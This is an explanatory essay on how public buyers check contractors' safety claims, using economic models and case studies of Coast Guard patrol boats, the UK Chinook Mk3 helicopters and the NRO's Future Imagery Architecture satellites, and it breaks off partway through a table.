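# How governments check contractors' safety claims when the contractors hold the expertise

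## Why public buyers struggle to check what contractors tell them

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies from outside suppliers. Most of it is routine, such as buying paper, fuel, cleaning and office computers. A smaller part consists of systems that only a few firms can build, such as military aircraft, satellites, spacecraft, armoured vehicles and, more recently, advanced AI. The contractor is the firm that designs, builds or supplies such a system under a government contract. Where several firms share the work, a prime contractor is responsible for the whole system. The process ends with acceptance, the buyer's formal decision that the delivered system meets the contract. The officials who make that decision usually know less about the system than the engineers who built it, and they rely at least partly on the contractor's own account of whether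 it works and is safe.

The seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the product, which economists call information asymmetry. Before signing, the buyer may be unable to tell a good product from a bad one. Economists call the effect of this hidden quality on a market adverse selection. After signing, the buyer may be unable to see how carefully the contractor is working. Because its effort is hidden, the contractor may be tempted to take less care, which is usually called moral hazard.

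### Hidden quality and hidden effort

The standard account of hidden quality, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are lemons (American slang for bad cars) and buyers do not. Good and bad cars must sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale drops, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

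In Akerlof's example, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly over a range, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Suppose the range runs from nothing to $20,000. At a price of $10,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $10,000. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $10,000. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

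Akerlof listed several ways markets cope with this problem: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller; and licences. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review of the work for which Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared a Nobel prize, sets out Spence's condition for believing a seller's signal. Sending the signal must cost a good seller sufficiently less than it costs a bad one. A written assurance of safety does poorly by that standard, because signing it costs a firm about the same whether or not the product is safe, unless someone is likely to discover a false assurance later and penalise the firm.

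The Academy illustrates hidden effort with a landowner and a tenant farmer who pays a share of the crop as rent. The landowner can measure the harvest, but the tenant knows more about the growing conditions and how much work went into the crop.

The US Coast Guard faced both problems in a project to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. Bollinger Shipyards, a Louisiana firm, took on the work in 2002 as part of Deepwater, a programme to renew the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft under a prime contractor called Integrated Coast Guard Systems. Before the conversion began, Bollinger gave the Coast Guard a calculation of how strong the longer hulls would be. The Coast Guard and the prime contractor later concluded that the calculation was false, according to a Justice Department statement in Defense Daily's *DoJ Sues Bollinger Over Failed Coast Guard Cutter Conversion Program*. By November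 2006 the hulls were deforming, some had breached, and the Coast Guard had withdrawn all eight converted boats. The government sued in 2011. A judge dismissed the suit in 2013, an appeals court revived it the next year, and the shipyard settled for $8.5 million in December 2015, Professional Mariner (2016) reported.

The boats' electronics had separate problems, which the Coast Guard missed because it checked too little. The contract required low-smoke cable, because ordinary cable gives off toxic fumes in a fire, and outside equipment that could withstand extreme weather. The contractor certified that it had met both requirements. Inspectors at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Coast Guard's parent department, found that it had met neither (DHS Office of Inspector General, *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project*, 2007). Around 85 cables per boat fell short of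 the low-smoke standard. The contractor had written on one boat's paperwork that the weather certification was "not really beneficial". The Coast Guard learned of the weather problem in July 2005, after it had accepted seven of the eight boats. The inspectors judged that officials would have caught this problem if they had reviewed the contractor's certificates.

### Why complex systems are worse than ordinary purchases

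A buyer who gets bad flour can go to another miller. *Improving Government Procurement* (Brown, Van Slyke and Potoski, 2010) uses the Deepwater records and more than a hundred interviews to explain why buyers lose that option with what it calls complex products, whose cost and quality neither side can easily define or verify. Few firms can make such a product, and the government is often the only customer. Once the government has signed a contract, the winning firm is the only realistic supplier.

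The contract is also incomplete. No contract covers every future event, but when nobody has yet built the system, the parties do not even know which events to plan for. Brown and colleagues add that the seller is uncertain too, which the used-car story leaves out. The buyer does not know what different capabilities will be worth, and the contractor does not know what they will cost to produce. Some wrong assurances therefore come from engineers who believed the design would work, and a buyer who looks only for bad faith will miss them.

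Switching contractors is also expensive, because both sides spend money on designs, tooling and procedures that have no value outside the project. A buyer who finds a serious fault halfway through can accept it, pay the existing contractor to fix it, or start again with a firm that has made none of those investments. Brown and colleagues call this lock-in. It also affects the contractor, which has nobody else to sell to. Each side can then exploit gaps in the contract to the other's disadvantage.

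Where a contract leaves gaps, the contractor chooses between doing the enforceable minimum and doing the job properly. Brown and colleagues compare this to hiring a comedian, whose contract can set the number of jokes but cannot ensure that they are funny. Similarly, a firm doing safety work can deliver every required analysis while doing very little of the thinking that the analyses are supposed to record.

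A buyer cannot easily tell from results whether a contractor made a full effort or skimped, as a small game in the Deepwater study illustrates. If both sides make a full effort, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both do the minimum, each gets 2. If only one side skimps, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Luck then adds either 2 or nothing to each side's payoff. A buyer who makes a full effort and ends up with 3 cannot tell whether the contractor also made a full effort and luck added nothing (3 + 0), or the contractor skimped and luck added 2 (1 + 2). The payoffs are only illustrative, but the problem is acute for safety, because a badly designed system can run for years before the circumstances arise that make it fail.

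### Four means of checking

A public buyer has four main means of narrowing the gap: the specification, its own expert staff, competition between bidders, and independent testing.

The specification is the part of the contract that lists what the system must do and what evidence the contractor must hand over. It gives the buyer specific promises to check and enforce, but it protects the buyer only against the failures its writers thought of. The patrol boat contract, for example, required a video surveillance system but did not say how many cameras it needed or ask for all-round coverage. The contractor fitted four cameras, which left gaps in the view, and the DHS Office of Inspector General had to conclude that this met the contract.

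Expert staff narrow the gap in knowledge between buyer and contractor. A buyer whose own staff know enough to set technical requirements, question the contractor and judge the answers is called an "intelligent customer", or a "smart buyer" in American writing. These staff can notice when a calculation rests on an odd assumption or a test report omits the hardest condition. But they are expensive, and a government that contracts out all its engineering may have no work left for its own engineers to learn from.

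Competition lets a buyer compare bidders' estimates of what is feasible and question a claim that only one of them makes. It also gives firms a reason not to disappoint the buyer, since they may lose the next contract. American law has favoured "full and open competition" since 1984. But competition is strongest before signing, when the product may exist only on paper, and weakest afterwards, when the buyer is locked in to one supplier. When quality is hard to judge, price is the easiest thing to compare, and a low price may come from the bidder that understands the job least.

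Independent testing is designed, run and reported by people who answer neither to the contractor nor to the buyer's own programme office. Independence from the programme office matters because its managers have budgets and deadlines to defend and may want the system to pass almost as much as the contractor does. A good test produces evidence that the contractor cannot adjust. However, it comes late, when changes cost most, and it covers only the conditions that the testers try.

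None of the four works without the others. Testers need a specification that defines a pass, and someone on the government's side must be competent to write it.

### The smart buyer

The case for putting staff first draws a good deal on the work of Donald Kettl, an American scholar of public administration. In *Sharing Power*, Kettl (1994) argued against reformers who wanted government to hand more of its work to private firms and let competition produce efficiency. He pointed out that government had been doing this since the Second World War with much less success than the reformers promised, because it rarely buys in truly competitive markets. In his cases, which included a federal telephone system, the clean-up of toxic waste sites and the production of nuclear weapons, management problems grew with the market's imperfections. Government can leave much of the checking to rival sellers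 in a competitive market, but in a weak one it has to know what it wants and judge for itself what it has bought.

In *Contracting Fairness*, later testimony to Congress, Kettl (2016) reduced smart buying to specifying clearly, choosing suppliers well and checking the quality of what arrives. One example shows how payment terms can reward hidden neglect. The US government's personnel office hired a company to carry out background checks on employees and based part of the company's pay on the number of clearances it approved. The company's staff began "flushing", or certifying unfinished investigations as complete. Kettl also judged that poor contract management affected half the federal activities on the Government Accountability Office's list of those most prone to waste and mismanagement. The Office is Congress's auditor, but the count depends on Kettl's own reading of its list and has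 no comparison group of well-run contracts. Studies of large samples of contracts give a better test of whether competent buyers get better results.

Steven Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, noted in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that by the early 2000s contracts took up 46% of the Defense Department's budget, 78% of NASA's and 94% of the Energy Department's. He argued that managing contracts is a core competence for such agencies, and that senior leaders should treat it as central to their job instead of leaving it to a back office, as they traditionally had. The work consists of planning the purchase, choosing the supplier and administering the contract after signing. Kelman conceded that the 1990s reforms, which cut rules and gave officials more discretion, had concentrated on planning and choosing and had largely ignored administration. Yet most evidence about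 a system's safety arrives during administration.

Deepwater's design followed the reformers' advice in many ways, with few rigid rules and broad freedom for the contractor to work out the solution. But Brown and colleagues found that the Coast Guard played a passive role and assigned too few experienced people to manage the contract, so the contractor made important decisions without enough input from the buyer.

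Checking the safety of a complex system takes technical knowledge as well as contract management, and this is where the idea of an intelligent customer differs from Kelman's position. Kelman held that a government that buys computers or job training need not know how to produce them. Contract management in his sense, with an official comparing the paperwork to the contract, was what the Coast Guard needed to catch the false weather certificates on the patrol boats. But it needed a naval architect to catch a wrong hull calculation before the shipyard cut any steel.

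### What a contractor's assurance is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show how much a contractor's assurance is worth. Suppose a buyer is 70% confident that a system is safe, and the contractor then says it is. Suppose also that contractors say this 95% of the time when a system is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, whether from optimism, ignorance or commercial pressure.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be safe and 300 unsafe. Contractors would vouch for 665 of the safe ones (95%) and 240 of the unsafe ones (80%). About 73% of the 905 systems they vouch for would be safe, so an assurance would raise the buyer's confidence by about three percentage points.

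If the buyer replaces the assurance with a test that 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe systems pass, the same 665 safe systems pass, but only 60 unsafe ones do. A pass then raises the buyer's confidence that a system is safe to 665 out of 725, or about 92%. The whole gain comes from passing fewer unsafe systems, since safe systems pass at the same rate in both cases.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Safe systems that get it | Unsafe systems that get it | Buyer's confidence, starting from 70% |
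|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor says the system is safe | 95% | 80% | about 73% |
| System passes the test | 95% | 20% | about 92% |

In the example, a contractor's refusal to vouch for a system is much more informative than its assurance. Only 35 of the 95 systems without an assurance are safe, so the buyer's confidence falls to about 37%. The value of a test also depends on who controls it. If the contractor can choose conditions easy enough that 60% of unsafe systems pass, a pass raises the buyer's confidence only to about 79%.

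### What testing cannot show

Even an honest test has severe limits when failures are rare. By the rule of three, if a system goes through *n* trials without failing, the buyer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial survives *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would therefore have been unlikely to produce a clean record. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, not having seen a harm does not mean that the risk is absent.

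If a buyer triggers an emergency shutdown system 300 times and it works every time, the buyer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses. If the contract allows only one failure in 1,000 uses, the same confidence requires 3,000 trials without a failure, which may be affordable, but a limit of one in a million requires three million. The trials must also resemble real use, or the result won't apply to it.

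Civil aviation requirements go far beyond these levels. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that this is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they doubted that anyone could demonstrate it for complex software. They calculated that an observer with no earlier opinion of a program, after watching it run without failure for some period, should give it an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of completing another billion.

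Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long it would take to observe a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they noted that cost seldom allows more than ten.

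Fixing faults during testing does not solve the buyer's problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first and the ones that rarely cause failures remain. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

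Computers have since become far cheaper, and engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had shifted the limits. But the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation matches the real world and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers taking a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work. How much a buyer can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

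For very low failure rates, the buyer needs evidence about the design as well as the test record. An engineer may have more confidence in a system because it is simple, because it changes little from a trusted predecessor, or because a mathematical proof rules out certain errors. Each kind of evidence has limits. A proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system in use. A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method that has succeeded on all eight of its past projects, with nothing else known about it, has a 90% chance of succeeding on the ninth, which is respectable for most purposes but far too low to support a one-in-a-billion claim. They found that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

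The contractor holds much of this evidence in design records, analyses and source code. A common way to bring it together is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The use and setting are essential because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes this point in calling for developers to make their claims explicit. Engineers disagree about how well safety cases work in practice.

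Governments also differ in how closely their own engineers follow the work behind a contractor's safety argument. Under oversight, government engineers check, direct or approve the contractor's technical work. Under insight, they watch the contractor's work and data but leave most technical decisions to the contractor. Insight needs fewer government staff but depends more on the contractor's data being complete.

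## The Chinook Mk3 helicopters: a specification that left out the safety evidence

The Chinook is a large transport helicopter with two rotors, built by the American firm Boeing. In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered 14 of them and decided that eight should be a special version, the Mk3, for special forces. The Mk3 was to have a longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation equipment. The ministry expected the eight to cost £259 million and the first six to arrive by November 1998. By December 2001 it had accepted all eight from Boeing, but it could not clear any of them for normal flying. The other six helicopters in the order, built to the ordinary Mk2a standard, flew satisfactorily from the start.

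The ministry lacked evidence that the Mk3 was safe, though it had not found the aircraft to be dangerous. Its contract gave it no right to the material it could have used to produce that evidence. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) gives the fullest account of how this happened. It was published by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

### The hybrid cockpit

Partway through the work, the displays for the weather radar and some other new systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force already flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, which would have solved the problem, but the Mk3 budget could not cover one. The ministry settled for a hybrid, used on no other Chinook, that kept part of the old analogue cockpit and added some of the new digital systems and displays.

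In a digital cockpit, software uses sensor readings to display the aircraft's height, speed and angle. Pilots can check the display against the horizon in clear weather, but in cloud they can't see the horizon, and their sense of balance is a poor substitute. A display that freezes or shows a believable but wrong angle can therefore lead a crew to fly a mechanically sound helicopter into the ground.

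The ministry therefore had two decisions to make about each aircraft. Acceptance meant agreeing that Boeing had delivered what the contract described. Military Aircraft Release meant declaring the aircraft safe to operate, which under UK defence standards required proof of the software's integrity. In March 1998 officials moved the date for entering service to 2002, partly to leave time for the release work. But they had scheduled that work for after delivery, when Boeing would already have fulfilled its contract.

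Officials planned the release around the Mk3's similarity to the Dutch helicopters, on which its displays and systems were based. They thought this similarity would support an adequate safety case, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and documents for the software in the avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems) against UK defence standards. The National Audit Office explained that the assumption failed because the Mk3's hybrid cockpit was unique.

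Similarity can be a good argument for a simple part, such as a bolt of the same steel carrying the same load. It is weaker for software, whose behaviour depends on what it is connected to. Suppose a display computer needs a fresh reading from another digital unit many times a second. If an older instrument now supplies that reading through a converter, the reading may arrive late, or the converter may keep repeating the last value after the instrument has failed. The display could then mislead a pilot even if the computer and the instrument had both worked faultlessly in other aircraft.

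Without proof that the Mk3 was safe, the ministry restricted it to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, where the pilot could steer by sight alone. This allowed only limited flight trials. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) quoted Edward Leigh, the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, calling the purchase "one of the most incompetent procurements of all time".

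### What evidence of software integrity consists of

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Another program turns it into machine code, the numbers that a computer runs. Firms usually treat source code as a trade secret and deliver only the machine code. A buyer can watch what the software does but cannot easily find out why, or what it would do in circumstances that have not yet come up.

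An assessor with full access starts from the hazards, such as a display that shows the wrong angle without any warning. The developer's documents should state what the software must do to prevent each hazard and which part of the program does it, and the assessor traces this down to individual lines of code. The assessor then analyses the code without running it, checking whether the program can use a value before it is set, whether a number can grow too large for the space reserved for it, and whether any route through the program skips a check. Test records show which routes the developer has tried, and change records show whether the version in the aircraft is the one that passed the tests.

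A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible routes through it, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Testers can try only a sample of these routes, but this kind of analysis can sometimes rule out a whole type of error on all of them.

Flying the helicopters could not replace the missing safety evidence. By the rule of three, eight aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would need 125 years without a display failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below one in 100,000 hours. The flight restrictions also made those hours weaker evidence. Flying in clear weather would expose gross errors, because the pilot could see that the display was wrong, but the Mk3 could not enter cloud, where the crew would depend on the displays and the sensors might behave differently.

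Software with a tangled structure or missing design records may be impossible to verify by analysis, even if it has run reliably for decades. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had indicated that it would allow access to some software data, but the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software in the cockpit did not suit the techniques.

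The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) gave the usual explanation of the affair, blaming the decision to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. Access was necessary, but on the auditors' account it might not have been enough. It would have been most useful for the ministry to demand access before signing. If the supplier had then refused, or admitted that nobody could analyse the code, the ministry would have known to choose a different cockpit.

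### The Chinook Mk2 lost in 1994

The Mk3 dispute is easily confused with an earlier one over Chinook software. In June 1994 a Chinook Mk2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The software disputed in that case was the Fadec (full authority digital engine control), which runs the engines and is unrelated to the Mk3's cockpit displays.

Outsiders did examine the Mk2's code. The ministry's contractor, EDS-Scicon, gave up in 1993 after examining less than 20% of it because it was finding so many anomalies, 485 in all, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous, since it can be anything from a mismatch between code and documents to a real error, but with so many, the assessors could not vouch for the program. The ministry also had its own software specialists at Boscombe Down,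 its aircraft testing centre. It put the Mk2 fleet into service without the approval of its airworthiness assessors, as the journalist Tony Collins reported in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*.

An RAF inquiry blamed the pilots. The Public Accounts Committee later called that finding "unsustainable" and said faulty software could have been a factor, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook: a breach of natural justice*. Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash. The government withdrew the finding of negligence in 2011 after an independent review.

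The ministry had no assessment of the Mk3 and kept it on the ground, which was more defensible than flying the Mk2 despite an unfavourable assessment. But the Mk2 episode makes the Mk3 contract harder to excuse. EDS-Scicon abandoned its work two years before the Mk3 order, so by 1995 the ministry had good reason to know that Chinook software might fail a close inspection and that its own specialists would want to see the code.

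### What the contract asked for

The contract had gaps beyond software. The National Audit Office found that it specified 32 of the 100 "essential elements" the ministry had listed for the helicopters. Another 23, such as the ability to carry troops, came with any Chinook, so the aircraft arrived with 55 of the 100. Officials had recognised in 1995 that the aircraft would fall short of the full requirement, and they meant to fit the rest later. In some cases the technology was not ready. For most of the missing elements, the ministry could find no record of why the contract left them out, but lack of money appeared to be a large part of the reason.

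The political argument that followed muddled these figures. The Public Accounts Committee reported that the contract had specified only 45 of the 100 elements. The ministry replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Seventh to Ninth Reports* (2005) that the contract had delivered 55. That was correct, but the ministry had written down and could enforce only 32, fewer than the 45 the committee had complained about.

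The auditors found that all eight helicopters Boeing sold the ministry met the contract and in some respects exceeded it. In the patrol boat case, by contrast, the contractor certified things that were untrue. The ministry could have checked every item in the Chinook contract, found them all in order, and still have had no evidence that the aircraft were safe to fly in cloud.

Boeing's conduct after delivery is less clear. Army Technology, citing a report in *The Times*, wrote that officials had not asked for the code when they ordered the helicopters and that Boeing then refused to hand it over. If so, Boeing was within its rights, and the ministry had little bargaining power because it already owned eight aircraft that only their makers fully understood. The same report said that officials had chosen their own avionics to save money, which the ministry denied. That denial is hard to reconcile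 with the auditors' finding that the ministry rejected the Dutch cockpit as unaffordable.

### Two repair plans and the final cost

In 2004 the National Audit Office estimated that bringing the Mk3 broadly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost about £127 million on top of the original £259 million, and that the helicopters would enter service in mid-2007. The ministry wrote the helicopters down in its accounts to their value as spare parts, though it described this as prudent accounting and kept open the option of selling them.

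After looking at twelve options and studying four in detail, the ministry chose a project called Fix to Field in June 2004. The project was to make the Mk3 airworthy and keep its special forces role. The first priced proposal was more than the ministry could afford, and negotiations to lower the price dragged on. Meanwhile, the helicopters sat in air-conditioned hangars in Wiltshire, according to The Independent.

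From mid-2006 the army needed more helicopters in Afghanistan. In March 2007 the ministry decided to cancel Fix to Field and convert the Mk3s into ordinary transport Chinooks, a project it called Reversion. It did not consult Boeing first, and the estimated cost of Reversion then rose by 70%. The ministry's defence, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth…* (2009), was that approaching Boeing would have cast doubt on Fix to Field before it was dropped, and that a formal investment appraisal would have taken several months. Both points are reasonable, but this was the second time the ministry had committed to a plan for these aircraft on an assumption it had not checked with the people who knew the answer.

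Auditors and officials disagreed about the switch. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence: Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) accepted that Reversion would make the aircraft available two years sooner, but judged that the switch would have been unnecessary if Fix to Field had moved faster. FlightGlobal reported the auditors' view that Fix to Field, though £85 million more expensive, was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable". The ministry held that Reversion was still the quickest and least risky way to get more Chinooks to Afghanistan.

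The total cost was at least £422 million, or about £53 million per helicopter, compared with an original estimate of £32 million each. The ministry got eight standard transport helicopters for that money, without the special forces equipment that had been the reason for the Mk3. Boeing announced the first test flight of a converted aircraft in July 2009, more than seven years after the ministry accepted the fleet.

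The delay also created safety risks. Special forces still had to fly at night, so in 2003 the ministry fitted some of its Mk2 Chinooks with bolt-on equipment called the Night Enhancement Package. The Public Accounts Committee found that the package made those helicopters harder to fly and that assessors considered it a key risk to airworthiness. The committee added that the shortage of helicopters had forced British troops to make more journeys by road, which was dangerous in Afghanistan.

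### Whether the British rules were too strict

Some of this supports a different view, that the helicopters were fine and the rules were at fault. Chinooks flew safely in many countries, and the Dutch used closely related avionics. The ministry suggested that other nations, including allies, would judge the Mk3 safe to fly. Its standards also required a kind of proof that no one can produce for some older software, however well it works. And grounding the Mk3 did not remove the risk to crews, because they flew the modified Mk2s instead. Officials who decide only whether one aircraft is safe enough may give too little weight to what crews will fly instead.

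The Public Accounts Committee had some sympathy with this. Its 2009 report called the failure to secure the code irresponsible, but also asked the ministry to take account of other nations' safety records with similar software. The ministry replied that it had already changed its rules to do so under three conditions: another country must have certified the system, the certifying body must show that it is competent, and the safety case must deal with any differences in how and where British forces will use the aircraft.

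The Mk3 would probably have failed the first of those conditions, because no other air force flew its hybrid cockpit and so there was no foreign record to use. Any claim about what allies would have decided is a guess, since none of them had to make the decision. Special forces also fly low and at night, when a wrong display leaves a crew little time to recover, so even a good record in ordinary transport flying would have needed careful handling. The objection is a fair criticism of a system that recognised too few kinds of evidence, but the evidence for this cockpit was still missing.

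### What a better specification would have said

The simplest improvement would have been to name the standard that the software had to meet and make acceptance depend on meeting it. Boeing would then have carried the risk of being unable to prove that the software met the standard, and would have charged for that risk. The higher price would have let the ministry compare the hybrid with the Dutch cockpit on their full costs instead of on the price of the hardware.

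The ministry also needed the right to have its own assessors or an outside firm study the source code, design documents and test records. A promise from Boeing alone would not have been enough, because other companies supplied parts of the avionics and controlled the data on them. A buyer can check code without owning it, either by paying for a licence limited to safety assessment or by sending assessors to read the code on the supplier's premises. How much access is enough is also unresolved for outside evaluators of AI models.

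When assessors get access matters as much as whether they get it. If they had seen a sample of the code and documents before the ministry committed to the hybrid, they could have reported, while a change of plan was still cheap, that the older software was unsuitable for analysis. The contract could also have required the safety argument to be reviewed whenever the design changed. The case for relying on the Dutch record was reasonable for a Dutch cockpit, but someone should have had to make that case again once the ministry chose a different cockpit.

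The policy the ministry described in 2009, in the reply HM Treasury published, covers much of this. The ministry promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way of assuring safety. It would obtain any licence rights it needed from the contractor or whichever other firm held them, and would count a refusal against a bidder. It also noted that foreign governments' export controls might restrict what a willing supplier could share.

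In 1995 the ministry had software assessors at Boscombe Down who knew what safety evidence they would ask for, so a complete lack of expertise does not convincingly explain why the specification left it out. More probably, the assessors' knowledge did not reach the people who drew up the contract, or was given too little weight against the budget. The Public Accounts Committee's first report concluded that officials had done too little early work to turn users' needs into a specification, and that the ministry could not say who had been responsible for the purchase. An intelligent customer needs to involve its experts before it signs and give them enough authority to hold up a purchase.

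In the 2005 reply published by HM Treasury, the ministry said its reforms, which included naming one accountable person for each project, would prevent the same problems from recurring. A much later UK Parliament report on defence procurement still found "an inconsistent approach to safety" and very poor accountability.

The Ministry of Defence is now buying 14 new extended-range Chinooks, according to its *Chinook Capability Sustainment Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (2022). In its 2024–25 report, the government's infrastructure authority warned of a certification risk because the schedule depended on the United States releasing information in time. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that the two governments had since made significant progress on this and that the programme was on track, according to UK Defence Journal's *Progress on Chinook extended range certification*.

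## The Future Imagery Architecture satellites: a low bid and a thin government staff

The Ministry of Defence's experts knew what evidence to ask for on the Chinook, but the contract did not reflect what they knew. In the same years, the US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and runs America's spy satellites, was choosing to rely on fewer experts of its own. In September 1999 it picked Boeing to build a new generation of imaging satellites under the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA) programme. Some would take pictures in visible and infrared light, and others would use radar, which works at night and through cloud. The government cancelled the first type, the optical satellites, in September 2005, before any had flown.

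The fullest public account is the NRO's own *Future Imagery Architecture Lessons Learned*, a set of declassified letters, briefings and meeting notes from 2002 to 2005, with many figures blacked out. Officials wrote most of it to explain to Congress what had gone wrong, so they had a reason to blame the contractor or a policy that had already lost support. But much of it is frank about the NRO's own mistakes.

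### The 1999 contest

Lockheed Martin had been the only American builder of picture-taking satellites for 40 years. It tried to halt the award to Boeing, but the Defense Department let the work go ahead after the NRO cited a "compelling national need", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Given Go-Ahead on Spy-Satellite Project*. Boeing led a team that included Hughes, Raytheon, Kodak and Harris, and its programme manager, Ed Nowinski, attributed the win to "a very hard-fought competition" (Boeing (1999)). Boeing's proposal promised twice the performance at half the cost, according to Aviation Week's *1999*.

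In a 2008 speech, Alden Munson, then the senior US intelligence official for acquisition, said Boeing had bid well below the money available, which is a common way for a firm to break into a new market (SpaceNews 2008). Former officials who reviewed the programme for the NRO in 2002 gave another reason for the low price. Each firm believed it had to win the contract, because the loser would have no expertise left by the time the work came up for bidding again.

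Munson also questioned how the government came to hold a contest "when there really weren't two fully qualified competitors". A buyer can normally check one bid against another. But if only one bidder has ever built such a system, the other may bid much lower because it has found a better method or because it has not understood the job, and the buyer cannot tell which from the prices alone.

The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) found that this was a wider problem. The Board advises the US defence secretary, and the group that wrote the report is usually called the Young panel after its chair, Thomas Young. The panel found that the existing supplier had lost more than 90% of recent contests for space systems. A newcomer can bid more optimistically than a supplier that knows what the last satellites cost. The panel recommended holding fewer contests,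 which would have suited Lockheed Martin. Young had retired from that company in 1995, and another panel member had been a vice president there. But Munson, for whom SpaceNews mentioned no such tie, drew much the same lesson.

### The winner's curse

Even honest bidders tend to produce a winning price that is too low, because the buyer picks the lowest bid. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose a group of satellites will cost $6 billion, and two firms each estimate the cost and bid that amount. Their errors are independent, average zero, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1.5 billion, so about two-thirds of their estimates fall between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion. The lower bid then falls short of the true cost by an average of the standard deviation divided by the square root of pi, or about $0.85 billion, which makes the average winning bid about $5.15 billion.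 With five bidders, the lowest bid averages about $4.26 billion.

| Number of honest bidders (true cost $6 billion) | Average lowest bid | Chance that the lowest bid is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 billion | 50% |
| 2 | $5.15 billion | 75% |
| 3 | $4.73 billion | 88% |
| 5 | $4.26 billion | 97% |

More bidders therefore make the winning price a worse guide to the true cost, which is a problem for a buyer who hopes competition will reveal that cost.

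The effect is stronger when one bidder knows less than the other. Suppose the errors in the existing supplier's cost estimates have a standard deviation of $0.5 billion, and the newcomer's $2.5 billion. Each still wins half the time, but the existing supplier's winning bids are on average about $80 million too low, while the newcomer's are almost $2 billion too low, because the newcomer mostly wins when it has greatly underestimated the cost.

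Honest error cannot fully explain what happened with FIA. In the two-bidder example, the winning bid is about 14% too low, but Munson said the estimate the government accepted was, by various estimates, three or four times too small. Honest error alone also would not make existing suppliers lose nine contests in ten. Newcomers were probably also bidding low on purpose or from habitual optimism.

A careful bidder could add a margin to its estimate, but it would then lose to a bolder rival. The FIA contract also gave bidders little reason to be careful. The government paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, so taxpayers covered most of any overrun.

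### Why an independent estimate helps

An independent cost estimate comes from analysts outside both the bidding firms and the office running the programme. It is not subject to the winner's curse because nobody chose it for being low.

The government's own cost estimate does not have to be more accurate than the bids. The NRO told the Senate that its cost group's estimates had differed from actual costs by 15%. This figure is a root mean square (the square root of the average squared percentage error), so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out. In 2004 an outside panel put the error at about 22% for four major new developments, which are more similar to FIA. The imaginary bidders above have an error of 25%, so the government's estimators were only slightly better. But if their estimates had no overall bias toward high or low, their estimate for the $6 billion job would average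 $6 billion, while the winning bid would average $5.15 billion.

A root mean square does not show whether the errors were mostly in the same direction, and four programmes are a small sample. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee told the 2004 panel that they had little confidence in the cost group's ability to estimate a new programme.

An independent estimate also helps only if officials use it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined six unclassified space programmes. *Space Acquisitions* (2006) describes three in which decision-makers used a lower figure despite having a higher independent estimate.

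| Satellites | Figure used | Independent estimate | Programme office's estimate by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS High (missile warning), 1996 | $3.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.2 billion, for three satellites instead of five |
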